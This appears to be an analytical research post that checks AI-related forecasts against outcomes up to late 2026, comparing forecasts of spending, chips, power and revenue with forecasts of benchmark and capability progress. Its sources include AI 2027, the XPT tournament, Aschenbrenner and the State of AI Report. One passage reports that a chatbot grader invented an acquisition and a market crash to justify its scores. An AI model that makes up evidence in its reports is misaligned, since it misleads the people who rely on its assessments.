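Much of the revenue error also came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualized revenue, but this included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, less than three months behind the result. Based on some respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks that many expected revenue to double or triple, in which case their forecasts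 would have been too low even with the right figure.

Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises. Some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others said the test was hard and didn't assume that the past trend would continue. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench. They reasoned that many companies were training their models to do well on it and that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start to climb, but the best score reached only 81%.

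The survey does not test whether inputs are easier to forecast than capability, because it had no questions about chips, capital expenditure or training compute. It compares test scores with revenue, which depends on what customers think the systems are worth. Respondents did forecast several benchmarks to within a few months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can predict capability. But the period was only a year, and they could see a recent trend for every benchmark.

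### AI 2027

AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and contains enough numbers for the group to check its accuracy later. Its supplement on compute predicts that AI chips will become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that factories will produce 1.65 times as much chip area, with production growth limited mainly by the supply of high-speed memory and of the packaging that connects memory to processors. Together, these rates would increase the world's stock of computing power about 2.25-fold a year.

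The supplement's figures for 2025 and 2026 can be compared with the estimates used earlier for Aschenbrenner's forecasts. The table's assumed growth in electric power is about 2.1-fold a year.

| AI 2027's forecast | Outcome | Ratio of outcome to forecast | Time-shift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 | About 20 million | 1.1 | 1 month early |
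| AI data centres need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | 18–30 gigawatts | 1.2–2.0 | 3–11 months early |
| Factories produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Sales of about 33 million | 1.3 | 4 months early |
| $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $765 billion to $1 trillion | 1.3–1.7 | 5–10 months early |

Even AI Futures Project, which many readers considered extreme, slightly underestimated the build-out. Its chip figures were within the uncertainty of the sales estimates, and its spending forecast was about as far off as Aschenbrenner's, although the group made it ten months later.

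By contrast, the group overestimated how fast capabilities would advance. When AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026, it found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. It judged compute to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, but it called its uncertainty about this extremely wide.

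The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the worst misses. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research fell even further behind, rising at 17% of the predicted pace, mainly because the group had revised its figure for early 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the rate of improvement had been close to what he expected but had started from a lower point.

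The time horizon forecast could count as a hit or a miss, depending on which curve is used. The graph the group published in April 2025 contained an error, and METR's measurements advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it showed. They advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the model that was supposed to produce the graph, so the model was almost exactly right for 2025.

The same model implied that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November, METR put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, and a model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon. Public models are still far behind this part of the forecast, though companies have stronger models they haven't released.

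Revenue was again a little ahead of the forecast. In the scenario, the leading company had $18 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The forecast for the end of 2026 was $55 billion, and Anthropic was already at about $65 billion in September. The leading company's valuation was below the forecast at first, but by the spring it had nearly reached the $1 trillion predicted for April.

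The group's later updates in 2026 narrowed the gap. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace and used 75% for their calculations. Some of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. By November the group judged that the speed-up of AI research, its weakest item in February, was five months ahead of the scenario.

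If progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace, then by mid-2027 a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. AI 2027 predicted a similar milestone for March of that year. An error of a few months would be small for such an ambitious scenario, but it is still only a projection.

AI 2027's input forecasts were therefore about right or somewhat too low, and most of its forecasts of technical progress were too high, at least until the autumn of 2026. This case fits the common view better than the others do. However, a small team was grading its own work, and its estimate of how far capability lagged depends heavily on a benchmark and on an estimate of research speed, which nobody can measure directly. The overall figure also depends on how much weight the team gave to compute questions.

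### Belief in continued scaling

| Case | Input forecasts | Capability forecasts | Are inputs easier to forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | Too high, partly on scientific supercomputers | Too low | Contradicts the claim, but weakly |
| XPT superforecasters | Too low by a factor of 4–7 on the costliest training run | Too low, with an average probability of 9.7% for what happened | Contradicts the claim |
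| AI Digest survey | None | Within 6 months on four of five benchmarks | Cannot tell |
| AI 2027 | About right or too low | Too high on most measures in February 2026, closer since | Supports the claim |

The XPT superforecasters and AI Futures Project differed most in what they expected of scaling. Many of the superforecasters thought the growth in training costs had stalled, or that a shortage of data or money would soon stop it. AI Futures Project assumed rapid growth and worked out how much the supply of chips would allow. If spending keeps growing, forecasters who assume growth will do better on inputs, regardless of what they know about capability.

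The XPT allows a cleaner comparison because its experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The experts expected more from AI. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 16%, compared with less than 4% for the superforecasters. They also gave a higher forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run, at $60 million, and the AI specialists among them gave two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters to the progress that occurred. The experts were therefore closer on both spending and capability, though their forecasts were still too low on both.

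Discussion didn't help the experts forecast spending, although the tournament was designed to let good arguments win. Their initial forecasts of spending on the largest experiment were much higher than the superforecasters' and more accurate, but the experts lowered them after hearing the other participants' arguments. The superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

The AI Digest survey gives less support to the idea that believers forecast better. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest and were slightly less accurate overall, by a margin that could be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about test scores but disagree about when AI will transform the economy. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects that transformation to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to economic change,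 not because he expects scores to rise slowly.

Some of the difference between the two groups is probably also due to timing. The superforecasters finished in 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone outside the leading companies knew how large GPT-4 was. AI Futures Project wrote in April 2025, when technology companies had already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending for the year. By then, predicting continued growth took much less foresight, and most of the 2025 outcomes were only months away.

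Cotra is a useful check on this, because she already expected scaling to continue when she built a forecasting model called Bio Anchors in 2020. She forecast that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, which was two to three times too high. The superforecasters missed by more, even though they made their forecast two years later and for a date one year earlier. In 2022 she became a little less confident in her figure because technology shares had fallen, which moved her in the right direction.

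Cotra has also done well on capability over short periods, finishing third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. But her January 2026 forecast of the time horizon already looked too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had at first decided this forecast had failed too, then concluded that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Cotra and AI Futures Project both expected compute to keep growing, but she underestimated how quickly time horizons would lengthen in 2026, while the group's model overestimated it.

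## Does the difference come from how forecasts are chosen and graded?

Of those four cases, only AI 2027 clearly shows forecasts of inputs doing better than forecasts of capability, and its creators graded it themselves. A sceptic could argue that the whole difference isn't real, because people remember the bold spending forecasts that came true, a sum of money is easier to check than a claim about "expert level" ability, and a forecast of a number can be nearly right while a forecast event either happens or doesn't.

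### Which forecasts get remembered

Anyone who judges forecasts of AI investment and compute by the famous ones will overestimate how accurate they were. At least five people or groups have graded Aschenbrenner's essay, in which he correctly predicted a spending boom that stock analysts didn't expect. The analysts' own forecasts were too low three years in a row, but consensus estimates are less interesting to review, so they get less scrutiny.

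Selection also affects capability forecasts, in a direction that depends on who collects them. AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", and most of its settled forecasts overestimated AI. The forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions* also mostly overestimated AI, but Taylor warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd, who relied more on panels and surveys, found that almost everyone had underestimated AI.

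The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a sample less affected by selection. Its authors publish about ten predictions a year and grade all of them a year later. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists 78 predictions since 2018. The authors have graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The same publisher, State of AI Report, also provides an example of selection. Its *The Calls We Got Right* presents 11 predictions, ten that came true and one that partly did. Two of them are about money flowing into AI, and both came true. The full list has several more predictions about investment, and many of those failed.

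A prediction is an input forecast here if it depends on money invested in AI, or on the size of a model or its training data (which together largely determine training compute). It is a capability forecast if it requires AI to reach some level on a test or in a game, or to produce a result in a named field of research. The other 45 predictions are about subjects such as takeovers, share prices, laws and popularity.

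| Kind of prediction | Graded | Hits | Partial | Misses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 45% |
| Capability | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 69% |
| Other | 45 | 19 | 11 | 15 | 42% |

Capability forecasts came true more often, contrary to the common view, but the sample is tiny. If both kinds of forecast were equally likely to come true, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The classification of some forecasts is also debatable. Including two predictions about research breakthroughs in no particular field, one right and one wrong, would change the capability score from 9 out of 13 to 10 out of 15.

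Some of the forecasters' verdicts on their own predictions are generous. They predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters, and counted a hit for a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth. They also predicted that game-playing agents would surpass humans, and counted that as a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction".

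Three of the five input hits are just as doubtful. The evidence for a 10-trillion-parameter model was a Microsoft demonstration of training at that scale. The evidence for $100 million of investment in organisations dedicated to AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was Anthropic's fundraising, but Anthropic mainly develops AI models. The third prediction required ten times the training data of an earlier model, and GPT-4 reportedly used about nine times as much. Counting these three and the two doubtful capability hits as misses leaves 2 hits out of 11 for inputs and 7 out of 13 for capability, so the input forecasts still have the lower success rate under stricter grading.

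But few of these input forecasts resemble Aschenbrenner's. Most concern a particular kind of investor, start-up or model, while his concern the whole world's spending or the largest site, whoever built it. State of AI Report attributes many of its misses to being too specific about transactions, such as predicted mergers of chip companies that never happened. The list is good evidence that being about money doesn't make a forecast easy, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts of totals.

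### Vague claims

Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025 or 2026 AI systems "will outpace many college graduates". In mid-2026, the two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* (2026) marked this as on track, citing a score of about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) had judged the claim true of homework and exams, but interpreted it more broadly and found "plenty of ambiguity" about whether he was right. Models improved between the two reviews, which may explain some of the disagreement. The rest comes from the claim itself, which doesn't specify the tasks at which AI would outpace graduates.

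A forecast can be vague even when it gives a percentage. In October 2025, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half the lines of code that Anthropic's staff added to shared programs. Counting all useful code, such as single-use scripts, would bring the share closer to the 90% that Amodei had predicted. *2025 in AI predictions* called his forecast "False in the relevant sense", because the number of lines isn't the relevant measure. Daring Fireball did count lines and judged him nearly right, but added that much of the AI's code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written, so a high share for AI need not mean that people were writing less.

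Vagueness can also help a capability forecast count as correct. When Aschenbrenner was writing, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. He expected the benchmark "to fall in the next generation or two", but gave neither a score nor a date. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this as a success and says the roughly 18 months it took almost exactly matched the predicted window. Scores did rise to around 90%, so the forecast was good, but a less generous grader could have chosen a stricter window.

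Input forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2025 Peter Wildeford thought it "very likely" that fully operational one-gigawatt data centres would exist before mid-2026. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed that mark in March if cooling counts, but only in the autumn if it doesn't. Revenue can be disputed too. According to the two-year scorecard, the most generous figure for AI revenue in the spring of 2026 was about $60 billion, while reports put OpenAI at a little over $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 to $20 billion. All fell short of Aschenbrenner's $100 billion, so the definition affects only how far the forecast missed. Disputes about inputs are usually over a few months or a factor of two or three, whereas people disagree about whether the forecast that AI would "outpace many college graduates" has come true at all.

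### A number or an event

The same forecast can count as good or bad depending on how the question is asked. The table shows five forecasts graded in three ways: whether the outcome reached the predicted level by the deadline, whether it was within 10% of that level, and how many months early or late it was.

| Forecast | Result | Reached in time? | Within 10%? | Time-shift error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
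| Analysts: cloud companies spend $289 billion in 2025 | $416 billion | Yes | No | 8 months early |
| Aschenbrenner: $500 billion of world AI investment in 2026 | $765 billion to $1 trillion | Yes | No | 8–13 months early |
| AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench in 2025 | 82% | Yes | No | 6 months early |
| AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | 80.9% | No | Yes | 5–13 months late |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025, applied to Anthropic | About 50% in October | No | No | Probably 1–5 months late |

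The analysts' forecast for 2025 was poor, but it counts as a success if the question is whether spending would reach $289 billion. Low forecasts always do well on such questions, which makes forecasts of AI investment look better than they were, because spending kept exceeding them. The two-year scorecard lists Aschenbrenner's investment forecast as "on track (exceeded)", although it was off by about as many months as the analysts' forecasts, or more.

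Amodei's forecast looks better when its error is measured in months. Redwood Research took his middle estimate to be about four and a half months and expected the true figure to be 9 to 15 months. Fortune (2026) reported in late January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If he was right, Anthropic passed 90% less than five months after Amodei's deadline. Cherny's figure is uncertain, because Redwood Research had already found another employee's claim of 90% to be false. Still, Amodei's forecast, which several graders marked as simply wrong, may have missed by less than Wall Street's spending forecasts did.

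People often forecast capability well when they predicted a number over a short period. Epoch AI found this for most of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. Forecasts of investment or compute can also fail when they are phrased as events. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and nobody was known to have done so.

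However, the form of the question can't explain the largest errors. A forecast of a date or a number can be nearly right, but the AI researchers' date for a famous mathematics problem was wrong by 28 years, and the Metaculus professionals' estimate of training compute was too low by a factor of 17.

### How AI 2027's grade depends on the average

Seven of the 15 graded numbers in AI 2027 were about compute, where its predictions were mostly on pace. The overall grade, roughly 65% of the predicted pace, is an average over categories. When AI Futures Project weights each prediction equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

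This choice greatly affects the dates people infer from the grade. AI 2027 puts the takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, in 2027. The group calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 84% gives roughly spring 2027 to summer 2028, so the choice of average moves the end of the takeoff by about a year.

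But weighting changes only the total, so it can't create a difference between compute and everything else. The mean of all 15 predictions was 75%, so if the seven compute predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. If compute ran at 90% of the predicted pace, the others averaged about 62%. Either way, the compute predictions did better than the rest, and the mean of all 15 partly hides the difference. Revenue, one of the other eight, was slightly ahead of the forecast, so some of the technical predictions must have done worse than these averages.

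### Who does the grading

Many graders are judging their own forecasts. The State of AI Report acknowledges that it does this, and it publishes a reason for each verdict so that readers can object. For example, it counts its prediction of a $1 billion training run as a miss but describes it as later "overtaken by events". That description is open to objection, because even the most expensive run of 2025 probably cost no more than $500 million, unless one counts the full price of the cluster.

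Amodei also graded himself. In October 2025 he said his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded moments later that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". AI Futures Project was harder on itself. It reported that progress was slower than it had predicted, and it chose the averages that made the shortfall look worse.

Chatbots did much of the work on two of the retrospectives. In *How did Leopold do?* Claude did the analysis, Gemini criticised it, and Jamie Harris supplied the prompts and presentation. Claude also helped with research and drafting for the two-year scorecard, but its author takes responsibility for the grades. The retrospectives aren't fully independent of one another, because the two-year scorecard cites the June 2025 audit as its evidence on effective compute.

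A forecast's grade can depend on which chatbot assigns it. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the newsletter writer dantaylorwatt had three chatbots grade the same 16 forecasts. ChatGPT gave an overall score of 6 out of 10, Claude 6.8 and Gemini 8. On the forecast that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up, ChatGPT gave 1 and Claude 0, but Gemini gave 10, citing a $9.5 billion purchase that never took place.

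Gemini also gave 9 out of 10 to a forecast that the AI investment bubble would start to deflate, citing a market crash in August 2025 that it had invented. The writer and ChatGPT both gave that forecast 5. A careless grader can therefore misgrade even a forecast about money, although anyone can find the error by looking up the figures.

### How much of the difference survives

Over periods of about a year, very little of the difference remains when both kinds of forecast are numbers and their errors are measured in months. On that basis, the analysts' spending forecasts and the AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts are about equally good. In the State of AI Report's list, capability forecasts even did better than forecasts of investment and compute.

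A difference remains for physical totals. Aschenbrenner and AI Futures Project were off by no more than about four months in forecasting the number of AI chips, and Aschenbrenner was about as close on the size of the largest site. Vagueness can't explain their success, because they gave figures or growth rates, and neither can self-grading, because Epoch AI estimated most of the outcomes. Selection might explain it, since both became well known partly because they took continued growth seriously. But the same selection applies to AI Futures Project's capability forecasts, which did worse.

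Input forecasts also seem to have been more accurate than capability forecasts over longer periods, though the evidence is thin. Cotra's five-year forecast of training cost was off by 10 to 17 months. Hypermind's four-year forecast for MATH was off by two to three years, and the LEAP panel's five-year forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was off by nearly five years. But the Metaculus professionals' forecast of training compute was off by 21 months over only three years. Long-range capability forecasts had the largest errors, though a handful of input forecasts is too few to show that they are much more accurate at that range.

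## Why can spending and construction be foreseen?

Forecasts of physical totals, such as the number of AI chips, held up best under stricter grading. People commonly give four explanations for such successes: companies place orders years ahead, only a few companies decide how much to spend, forecasts attract the money they predict, and large totals change smoothly. Each explanation can be tested because it implies that certain other forecasts should fail.

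### From an empty field to a running data centre

A developer usually starts by asking the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether the grid can carry the load, plans upgrades, buys equipment, builds lines and a substation, and gets regulatory approval. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the average wait in the United States at four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports delivery times of two to three years for transformers and about five years for gas turbines.

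The building itself goes up faster. In most American markets, the shell takes 18 to 24 months. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, while workers fit out the interior, install racks of servers and connect them. Epoch AI found that developers at the sites it has tracked took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

A determined company can beat the usual schedule. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Other developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by initially generating their own electricity from gas, as at Abilene.

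A company that wants a gigawatt of power for a data center in 2028 has normally left evidence by 2026, such as a permit application or cleared land visible in satellite photos. This evidence covers only the next few years. The data behind Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* extend to 2030, but the group thinks they probably include the actual largest data centers only up to 2028.

### Reading the orders

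Anthropic's stock-market filing contains an unusually detailed list of orders. The company disclosed on 2 November that it had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Reporters have given other totals because they used different versions of the filing and counted different contracts. One example from late October is Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

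Anthropic's commitments for the next year are much firmer than its later ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Agreements that still depend on conditions or that one side can end make up only 6% of that sum, compared with 25% of everything due later. The conditions include whether suppliers can find finance, sites and regulatory approval. About half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

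Outsiders could find some of these orders before the filing came out. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors traced several of them through other companies' documents, including a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. But a CoreWeave deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion appeared in a press release and in none of CoreWeave's filings. Outsiders also have to avoid counting the same data centre twice, since Anthropic's payments to Amazon and Google help pay for data centres already included in those companies' capital expenditure.

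Forecasters who counted orders have mostly done well over a year or two, as we would expect if orders explain the successful forecasts. The IEA bases its model of data-centre electricity use on server shipments and the industry's projections of shipments for the next five years. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres' electricity demand grew 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projections. For the compute supplement to AI 2027, Romeo Dean started from suppliers' expansion plans. TSMC had announced that it would multiply its capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, by 1.6 each year. Dean expected the company to double its output instead, then lowered his estimate because newer chips are harder to make. His chip forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were only slightly too low.

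Orders also explain why spending forecasts tended to be too low. A list of orders at the start of the year leaves out what companies add later. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, for example, was $111.1 billion in a version of the filing that Reuters saw in September, and $121.3 billion by November.

The stock analysts who forecast too little spending could have read the same announcements as everyone else. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that anyone who read specialist chip research and AMD's presentations to investors could have worked out most of his infrastructure predictions. Most professional forecasters gave this information too little weight, so orders make an accurate forecast possible but not likely.

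### A handful of companies

A few companies account for most AI investment. The IEA puts the 2026 spending plans of the largest cloud companies, including some specialist providers, at $715 billion. That is close to the lower estimate of all AI investment for the year, although some of the $715 billion is not for AI. Chip supply is similarly concentrated. Dean estimated that TSMC had about 90% of its market and the memory maker SK Hynix about 60% of its own.

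The few people who decide this spending should be able to forecast the total better than outsiders can, and they did. The companies' plans for 2026 were closer to actual spending than the analysts' January consensus was. This is partly because the companies published most of their plans after the analysts had made their forecasts.

A decision made by only a few people can still be hard for outsiders to predict. A single company decides the size of the largest training run, yet the Metaculus professionals' forecast of it was far too low. Cloud companies tell shareholders what they plan to spend, but those professionals had no such announcement about the size of GPT-4. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* shows that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about governments, where few people decide, did much worse than his forecasts about computing and energy. For instance, he expected tighter export controls on chips,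 but the United States loosened them.

Spending and construction seem easier to foresee partly because companies announce their budgets and then have strong reasons to carry them out. A company that has signed a lease and bought turbines loses money if it backs out. In September, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story, Anthropic put its planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. For about 80% of that, it either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. But it could largely cancel its deal with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. Forecasters should give these two kinds of commitment very different weights.

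Executives such as Anthropic's Amodei can choose how many chips their companies rent, but they have no such control over what their systems will be able to do or the month in which AI starts writing 90% of the code.

### Forecasts that attract money

A forecast can also come true because people act on it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers treated the prediction as a schedule, using shared roadmaps based on it to plan their investments.

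AI companies also order computing capacity based on forecasts of their revenue. In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its revenue forecasts.

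Some suppliers help finance the purchases they have predicted. AMD, for example, committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity expected to exceed $20 billion. The share purchase is tiny compared with the market for AI chips that AMD had forecast, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic and supply it, so this circular financing extends beyond one deal. Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund based on his own predictions, though nobody has shown that his essay or his fund noticeably changed total spending.

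If the forecasts had been self-fulfilling, spending should have ended up near the ones investors believed. Instead, it far exceeded both the Wall Street consensus and Aschenbrenner's figure. General enthusiasm about AI may still have raised spending, but these particular forecasts can't have caused an outcome so far above them. Forecasts kept secret from investors would provide a better test of foresight.

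Customer demand is another test of whether belief alone drives the spending. If it does, companies will build data centres that customers don't use, as happened with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The telecoms company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling only about once a year. Telecoms companies raised money on WorldCom's figure and laid far more fibre than anyone needed, and most of it was still unused when the market crashed. Someone who forecast construction from the companies' plans would have been right for several years, even though the demand forecast behind those plans was badly wrong.

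AI has done better on this test so far. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so customers are using much of the computing capacity it ordered. Some of those customers are also its investors, which weakens the evidence a little.

### Totals and single projects

Large totals are easier to forecast than single projects because separate errors partly cancel. Sightline Climate figures cited by the construction-software company Archdesk show that 26% of the data-centre capacity expected in 2025 was delayed. For 2026, Sightline tracked about 16 gigawatts across roughly 140 projects, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction at the time.

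Suppose 140 projects of equal size each have a 26% chance of finishing late, independently of one another. On average, 74% will finish on time, with a standard deviation of √(0.26 × 0.74 / 140), or just under 4 percentage points. A forecaster who knows the usual rate of delay can therefore predict the total completed on time well without knowing which projects will be late.

This result depends on the projects' delays being independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two projects' delays and n is the number of projects, the variance of the share that finish on time is 0.26 × 0.74 × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 20 points, and adding more projects hardly reduces it. A shortage of memory chips or a rise in interest rates delays many projects at once, so it can make a forecast of the total badly wrong too.

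Adding up projects also doesn't remove a bias they share. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users waiting for a connection, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. The IEA warns that developers may build only a limited and uncertain share of such projects. Levy (2025) reported that American lawmakers and regulators had begun to wonder whether they could trust utilities' forecasts, including some in which electricity needs would double or triple within a few years.

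The record of individual sites and the worldwide total fits this explanation. One developer cut its plans for Goodnight, a Texas site, from seven buildings to as few as three or four, and Stargate's sites have fallen behind schedule, but the world's stock of chips stayed close to the forecasts.

### Revenue and longer periods

Revenue helps to separate these explanations. It is a dollar total spread over many customers, but the customers decide it, and many can stop paying at short notice. Measured in months, revenue forecasts still missed by slightly less than the analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure. If orders were essential to a good forecast, the revenue forecasts should have missed by much more.

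Revenue still looks less predictable in dollars because it grows much faster and its growth can change speed abruptly. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimated that revenue barely rose between July and September.

The comparison is imperfect because chip supply also limits revenue. Anthropic told investors that it expects the supply of computing power to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. If so, anyone who can forecast chip supply can also partly forecast next year's revenue.

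Forecasts that reach beyond existing orders are harder, and people who forecast inputs have often gotten them wrong. Cotra's five-year forecast of training cost, for example, was much too high. American utilities' forecasts are also unstable. *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads* (neillh, 2025) reposts figures from the consultancy Grid Strategies, in which forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 gigawatts to 166 in three years. The two forecasts cover different years, but they differ so much that at least one must be badly wrong.

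The IEA's long-range forecast has been much steadier. It expected data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 and raised that to 950 a year later, as currentclimatedp notes in *The IEA Weighs in*. This steadiness doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, which nobody can check until the end of the decade.

### Coal for the internet

People have been confident and wrong about computers' electricity use before. In 1999, the *Forbes* article "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, claimed that Americans burned about a pound of coal to create, store and move two megabytes of data. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article.

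American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes the main calculation. At least 100 million devices on the internet supposedly used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8% of American demand. That works out at 2,900 kilowatt-hours per device, or a constant 330 watts. Huber and Mills put all computers and chips at 13% of demand and thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would need half of the grid within a decade.

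The starting figure for internet-related electricity use was already wrong. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced its assumptions with measurements where they could, and cut it by a factor of about eight in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999). By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. That figure excludes home and office computers, but even in 2024 all computing used only about 6% of the world's electricity, as Koomey (2026) reports in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*.

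This was an input forecast about a large total, and it failed because the forecasters didn't know how much electricity computers were already using. Today's forecasters have better data, since Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and the IEA can count servers. Lovins (2025), who disputed the 1999 claims, warns of a similar danger now, that investors could overbuild data centres and power stations by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because AI's efficiency improves so quickly.

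In the 1970s, utilities invested on the assumption that electricity use would keep growing in step with the economy, as it had for two decades. According to the policy group ARI, forecasters overlooked slowing economic growth and changes in industry. The forecasts failed even though few companies decided what to build and they had to order it years ahead. Long lead times make next year's construction easier to foresee, but they also force companies to guess demand much further into the future.

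In studies of older technology forecasts, numerical and short-term predictions were more accurate. In a 2002 review, Richard Albright assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. His panel judged about 80% of the predictions on computing and communications correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady improvements in the underlying components.

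In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasts made by different methods. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate about when something would happen, but more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones.

Neither study compares inputs with capability. Most of Kahn and Wiener's predictions were about what technology would do, and the ones about computers were the most accurate. The history therefore supports extending a well-measured trend over a short period, whether in spending or in performance.

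### What could slow construction now

When recent spending forecasts were wrong, they were usually too low. The next ones could be too high, because suppliers are struggling to keep up with demand. The IEA has moved its high-growth scenario closer to its central one for the next few years, since shortages make very fast growth less likely.

Grid connections are the most visible limit. The IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power to avoid the wait for grid connections, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction in the spring of 2026. In August, RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty* reported that planners were still getting conflicting signals about how fast demand would grow. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American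 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

Packaging limited chip production in 2025, and memory became a bottleneck around the end of that year. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

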